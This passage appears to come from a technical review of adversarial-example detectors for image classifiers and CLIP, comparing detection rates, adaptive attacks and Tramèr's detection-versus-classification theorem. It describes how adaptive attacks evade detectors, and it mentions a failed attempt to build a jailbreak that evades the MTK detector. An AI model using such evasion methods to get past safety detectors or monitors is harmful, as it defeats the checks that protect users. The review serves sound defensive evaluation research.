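The 2022 study by Moitra and colleagues covers a wider range of attacks. Their detector is a separate three-layer network whose only input is the image, so it needs no access to the classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-100 images, half of them attacked with PGD, to produce small activations for clean images and large ones for attacked images. They use the average size of the activations as the detection score and set the threshold so that 5% of a sample of clean images exceed it.

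The AUROCs in this study seem to describe a single threshold, because they change when the group moves it, which an ordinary AUROC would not do. In that case each one equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}\right),$$

and with 5% false alarms we can work out roughly how many attacks the detector caught.

| Attack | AUROC | Approximate share caught |
|---|---|---|
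| FGSM, PGD | 0.97 to 0.98 | Nearly all |
| Random noise | 0.98 | Nearly all |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.79 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 0.79 | 63% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.78 | 61% |
| AutoAttack | 0.79 | 63% |
| FAB | 0.50 | 5% |

The detector fails on FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Moitra's group explain that this change is too small to affect the detection score. They conclude from FAB that the detector fails on decision-based attacks, but FAB uses gradients. Square Attack, which searches without gradients, did no better or worse against the detector than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses them. The detector also reacts to random noise, so it probably measures how much an image has changed at the pixel level.

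In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector trained on white-box attacks catches black-box attacks, and vice versa. Their detector builds a graph of the parts of a network that respond strongly to an input and the connections between them, and a second network classifies the graph. After training on white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, it was 98.3% accurate on each of three black-box attacks: Square Attack, SPSA (which estimates gradients) and a transfer attack. After training on the black-box attacks, it was 96.7% accurate on PGD and 100% accurate on FGSM and Auto-PGD.

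This suggests that both families disturb the network in similar ways. But the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and such large changes may be easy to detect whichever attack produced them. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 60 inputs, where 98.3% accuracy would mean one mistake.

Whether a detector catches a new attack may depend more on the attack's norm than on how the attack finds the perturbation. *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that its detector behaved similarly on three $L_\infty$ attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, while its results on Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack varied across datasets. For one CLIP model on CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUROC of 99.6% on the Carlini-Wagner attack after training on it, but 90.4% after training on PGD. On AutoAttack, which has the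 same norm and budget as their PGD attack, training on PGD instead of AutoAttack lowered the AUROC by only about one point.

### VoteAlign and low false-alarm rates

Comparing detectors at a 5% false-alarm rate misses differences that matter when attacks are rare. Wan and Yang compared detectors for CLIP at a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, using 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs to set the thresholds and another 100,000 to count false alarms. Their own detector, VoteAlign, uses three small models to score activations from three of CLIP's layers. It raises an alarm only if their average score exceeds the threshold and a separate linear SVM also flags the image.

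Wan and Yang trained the three models on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD-attacked images. Two of the models also learned to rank attacks above the 1% of clean images that looked most like attacks, since these images determine how high a strict threshold has to be. In repeated training runs, flagging an image only when the SVM also classified it as an attack removed 62% of the false alarms and increased missed attacks by an average of 0.2 per run, out of 3,066 attacks.

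The table gives the share of successful attacks that each detector caught. TTP, CSR and Defend-CLIP each alter an image and check how CLIP's response changes. TTP adds padding around the image, CSR filters out some of its fine or coarse detail, and Defend-CLIP adds noise. GeoLID is a version of GeoDetect that uses LID. One of the two Auto-PGD attacks maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other maximises DLR, which compares the gaps between the model's highest scores and doesn't depend on their overall scale.

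| Detector | False alarms | PGD, 40 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.48% | 100% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| CSR | 0.099% | 76.55% | 98.79% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| GeoLID | 0.096% | 22.31% | 27.07% | 12.59% | 26.65% |
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.80% | 0.10% | 53.91% | 0.26% |

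Changing only the attack's loss lowered CSR's detection rate from 98.79% to 18.55% and raised Defend-CLIP's from 0.10% to 53.91%. Detection can therefore vary as much between two attacks with the same access, norm and budget as between attacks from separate families. VoteAlign caught nearly all examples from both attacks without having trained on either.

If one input in 10,000 were an attack, about 27% of VoteAlign's alarms would be real, compared with less than 1% for the detectors in the earlier calculation. GeoLID's low detection rates suggest that LID may perform poorly at strict thresholds, though Wan and Yang trained it on only 256 pairs and used a perturbation budget of 3/255, less than half the budget in GeoDetect's own tests.

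Thresholds can also fail on new kinds of clean data. With a threshold set on ImageNet for 0.5% false alarms, GeoLID flagged 57% of 2,000 clean satellite photographs, while VoteAlign flagged none.

VoteAlign's results cover a narrower range of attacks than the number of columns suggests. Every attack used the $L_\infty$ norm and the same budget. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, but it tries its gradient-based components first, and each detector's rate on AutoAttack is almost the same as on Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Most of the AutoAttack images therefore probably came from Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. How well VoteAlign detects search-based, smallest-change or on-manifold attacks remains unknown.

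## Can manifold-based detection withstand an attacker who adapts to it?

VoteAlign caught nearly every attack that Wan and Yang ran, but those attacks were designed only to fool CLIP, and the detectors scored the images afterwards. An attacker who knows about the detector can run an adaptive attack, which searches for an image that fools the classifier and also passes the detector. That image may lie in a different part of ambient space from the ones Wan and Yang tested.

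### Why the two attacks land in different places

The perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can alter each image. An ordinary attack stops at the first altered image it reaches that the classifier gets wrong. An adaptive attack needs one that the classifier gets wrong and that also raises no alarm in the detector, which may take a larger change. If no such image exists within the budget, the detector protects the original, but we can't tell from where an ordinary attack stops whether one exists.

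The tilted classifier from earlier makes the difference concrete. With a tilt of 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, its shortest attack has an $L_2$ length of 0.178 and ends 0.175 away from the axis that holds the data. Suppose a detector measures the distance from the axis perfectly and flags anything beyond a limit $\tau$. For any $\tau$ below 0.175, the best undetected attack moves $\tau$ away from the axis and covers the rest of the way along it, so its length is

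$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + (1 - 5.54\,\tau)^2}.$$

| Limit $\tau$ | Ordinary attack | Shortest undetected change | Compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Caught | 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 0.10 | Caught | 0.46 | 2.6 times |
| 0.05 | Caught | 0.72 | 4.1 times |
| 0 | Caught | 1.00 | 5.6 times |

Testing with only the ordinary attack would show perfect detection in every row. If the detector allows no distance from the manifold, the attacker has to go halfway to the other class, where the correct answer changes, so the protection is complete. But real photographs scatter around their manifold, so a defender has to allow some distance. With a limit of 0.15, the attacker needs only a slightly larger change.

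Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that most existing attacks produce examples that are either unusually close to the decision boundary, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does, or classified with unusually high confidence, as PGD does. Either trait makes an attack easy to detect, but an adaptive attack can avoid both by matching clean images in confidence and in distance from the boundary. A detection rate on ordinary attacks therefore applies only to the kinds of examples those attacks tend to find, and other adversarial examples may exist within the same perturbation limit.

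### What the re-evaluations found

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. Against an attacker with full access, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets.

Kernel density was one of the detectors whose performance depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attacks that were not adapted to it, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density score than the original images. On MNIST it caught ordinary attacks. Adaptive attacks still evaded it, but their average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to start noticing. Keeping the detector's data secret did not help, because an attacker who estimated the density from 5% of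 the training images, while the defender used the other 95%, needed no larger change.

Another of the ten detectors had picked up a quirk of how MNIST was made. Attacked digits differed from clean ones mainly in directions where clean digits hardly vary, which seemed to confirm the manifold account. But those directions consisted largely of border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST and which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared.

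Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partly. Three of the nine rely on the geometry of the data:

- PixelDefend, which also replaces each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack on CIFAR-10. The new figure was 9%.
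- Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Its accuracy on MNIST fell to 55%. But the researchers also found adversarial examples on the generator's own manifold, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, so they put the accuracy of the underlying principle at 0%.
- With LID as the detector, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 5%, although the attacker ignored the detector entirely. LID missed adversarial examples with high confidence. Its designers told the researchers that they had not meant it as a defence.

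The LID result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that confident attacks land farther from the manifold, and with LID's AUROC of 99.8% on a 50-step attack. One possible reason is that an image pushed deep into the wrong class can have ordinary activations in the later layers, just as it can have an ordinary kernel density score. The image can then be farther from normal data in pixel space but closer to it inside the network.

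By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen of these defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of each one. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results.

Several of the thirteen were detectors. Roth and colleagues built one that checks whether added noise changes the classifier's scores. Yin and colleagues trained one detector per class on adversarial examples, and used them either to check a separate classifier or as the classifier itself. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for these and for PixelDefend, all at an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255.

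| Defence | Measure | Original | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Accuracy under attack | 46% | 9% |
| Noise test (Roth) | Share of attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Class detectors with a separate classifier (Yin) | Accuracy under attack, 5% false alarms | 30% | 11% |
| Class detectors as the classifier (Yin) | Accuracy under attack, 5% false alarms | 55% | 37% |

A detector from Hu and colleagues combined a noise test with a measure of closeness to the decision boundary, so an input had to look normal on both. An adaptive attack still reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 without being detected, so combining signals doesn't guarantee robustness either. Yin's detectors kept the most accuracy, probably because they were adversarially trained, but 37% is still less than adversarial training achieves without a detector.

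### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has a limited advantage over classification, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct class or rejects. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects:

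1. Run the detector on the input $\hat{x}$. If it returns a class, give that class as the answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and give that image's class.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its answer is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is bound to succeed, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ instead, but

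$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so the detector's answer for $x'$ is correct too. The classifier never has to guess, and it is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the detector was robust at $\epsilon$.

The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The same reasoning is why an error-correcting code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. Tramèr also proved the converse. A defender with a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can build a detector robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified image within $\epsilon/2$.

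A defender who could recognise every harmful step off the manifold up to a given length could therefore also undo steps half as long, by searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts. For the same reason, the earlier defence that replaces each input with the closest generated image can correct steps only half as long as those a detector could catch.

### Checking strong claims

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detection result is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best classifier Tramèr knew of had about 79%. Many papers report only error rates, so Tramèr estimates the robust accuracy they imply as at least

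$$1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{missed-attack rate} + \text{classifier's ordinary error rate}).$$

Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table shows three that appeared earlier.

| Detector | Data and budget $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST, $L_2$, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
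| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |

These figures rest on the assumption that detection rates on a few fixed attacks hold for every attack. Some of the designers claimed less than that, but a reader has to take "robust" to mean robust to every attack. An adaptive test doesn't always fix the problem. One MNIST detector from 2021 did well in its designers' own adaptive test at an $L_2$ budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could swap in a different digit.

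We can apply the same test to VoteAlign. PGD turned 5,000 photographs into 3,066 successful attacks at 3/255, and VoteAlign missed one of them. If no attack could do better, the theorem would give a classifier with at least 61% accuracy at 1.5/255, built on a CLIP model without robust training. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 55% accuracy at the smaller budget of 1/255. Robust classifiers may have improved since 2021, but a result this strong without robust training would be surprising, so an adaptive attack would probably lower VoteAlign's detection rate. Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to attacks aimed at the classifier.

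### What the theorem does not rule out

The classifier in the proof may be far too slow to use, because step 2 searches a region with thousands of dimensions for an image that a neural network accepts, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this. So a fast robust detector could exist even if a fast robust classifier does not.

Tramèr thinks a strong detection claim should surprise us anyway, because nobody knows how to gain robustness by spending more computation on each input. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but this doesn't carry over to new images, and the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr's argument is a judgement about current methods, though, and someone could still find a way to use the extra computation.

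The theorem also allows a detector to withstand perturbations twice as large as a classifier can. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit this well. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not cover some defences. Its proof relies on the triangle inequality, which the size of an adversarial patch (a visible, sticker-like area that an attacker may fill freely) does not obey. The proof also assumes that the system evaluates each input separately, so it doesn't cover detectors that use a user's past queries or whole batches. And it concerns the worst possible attack, whereas a real attacker may have only a few queries and no copy of the model.

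### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if it cannot stop them all. One good example among the ten detectors of 2017 is the test from Feinman's group that switches off random units. Adaptive attacks beat it 98% of the time, but the average $L_2$ change on CIFAR-10 rose about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. But the changes were still invisible, and 1.1 is well below the $L_2$ change of 1.74 that the usual $L_\infty$ budget allows.

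Extra computing time is a weaker obstacle to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is right if the attacker has a copy of the model, but if they have to query a live service, each additional query costs money and may reveal the attack.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the adaptive tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, attacks on image and text together gave uneven results, as did attacks on the image alone. On the transformer version of CLIP, the AUROC of LID fell from 97% to 52% on Flickr30k, but only from 99% to 87% on COCO. These tests fixed the budget at 8/255, so they show how well the detector still separates attacks of that size, but not how much larger a change the attacker would need to evade it reliably.

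The detector in *Learning to Verify* was designed to resist adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (a set of somewhat larger photographs), it outperformed every other detector tested when the attacks targeted each detector's own score. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught a substantial share of the successful attacks. But a version without the "signature" that guides its training had a higher AUROC under adaptive attack, so the signature may not be the source of the robustness.

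Failed adaptive attacks can suggest that a detector is robust but can't prove it, whereas one successful attack is enough to refute the claim. Zhang's group mostly failed to build a jailbreak that evades MTK, which may mean that MTK is hard to evade or that the attempts were poor.

### What a credible test includes

Adaptive tests are now common. *USAD* gives the attacker full access to both classifier and detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses attacks on both for its final evaluation, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far also include an adaptive test. But all thirteen defences that fell in 2020 had come through their designers' own evaluations, most of which included adaptive attacks, so the quality of the test matters as much as its presence. Taken together, the re-evaluations suggest the following standards:

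- The claim should name the dataset, the norm, the budget, the false-alarm rate and what the attacker knows. Athalye's group would let the attacker know at least the model's design and training method, and send it queries.
- Researchers should design the adaptive attack after the detector is final, and for that detector in particular. Tramèr and colleagues point out that automated tools such as AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to many detectors. They would move results on ordinary attacks to an appendix.
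- Results should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each evade a detector on a different 40% of images, each one alone suggests 60% protection, but the true figure is at most 20%.
- False alarms need a strict limit and enough clean images to check it. Carlini and Wagner asked in 2017 for detection rates at 1% false alarms. Wan and Yang's 27 false alarms in 100,000 images put VoteAlign's true rate below 0.037% with 95% confidence.
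- The test should raise the budget until the defence fails. This shows how much larger a change the detector forces on the attacker. If an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images, something is wrong with the attack.
- Search-based attacks should accompany gradient-based ones. If they do better, the model's gradients are probably misleading the attack, and the defence may look stronger than it is. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass this and the other usual checks for misleading gradients and still depend on them.
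- MNIST alone is not enough, as the border pixels showed, and other researchers need the code to repeat the test.
- Authors should compare the result with the best robust classifier at half the budget, as Tramèr recommends.
- A manifold-based detector should also face attacks confined to a learned manifold, like those found for Defense-GAN.
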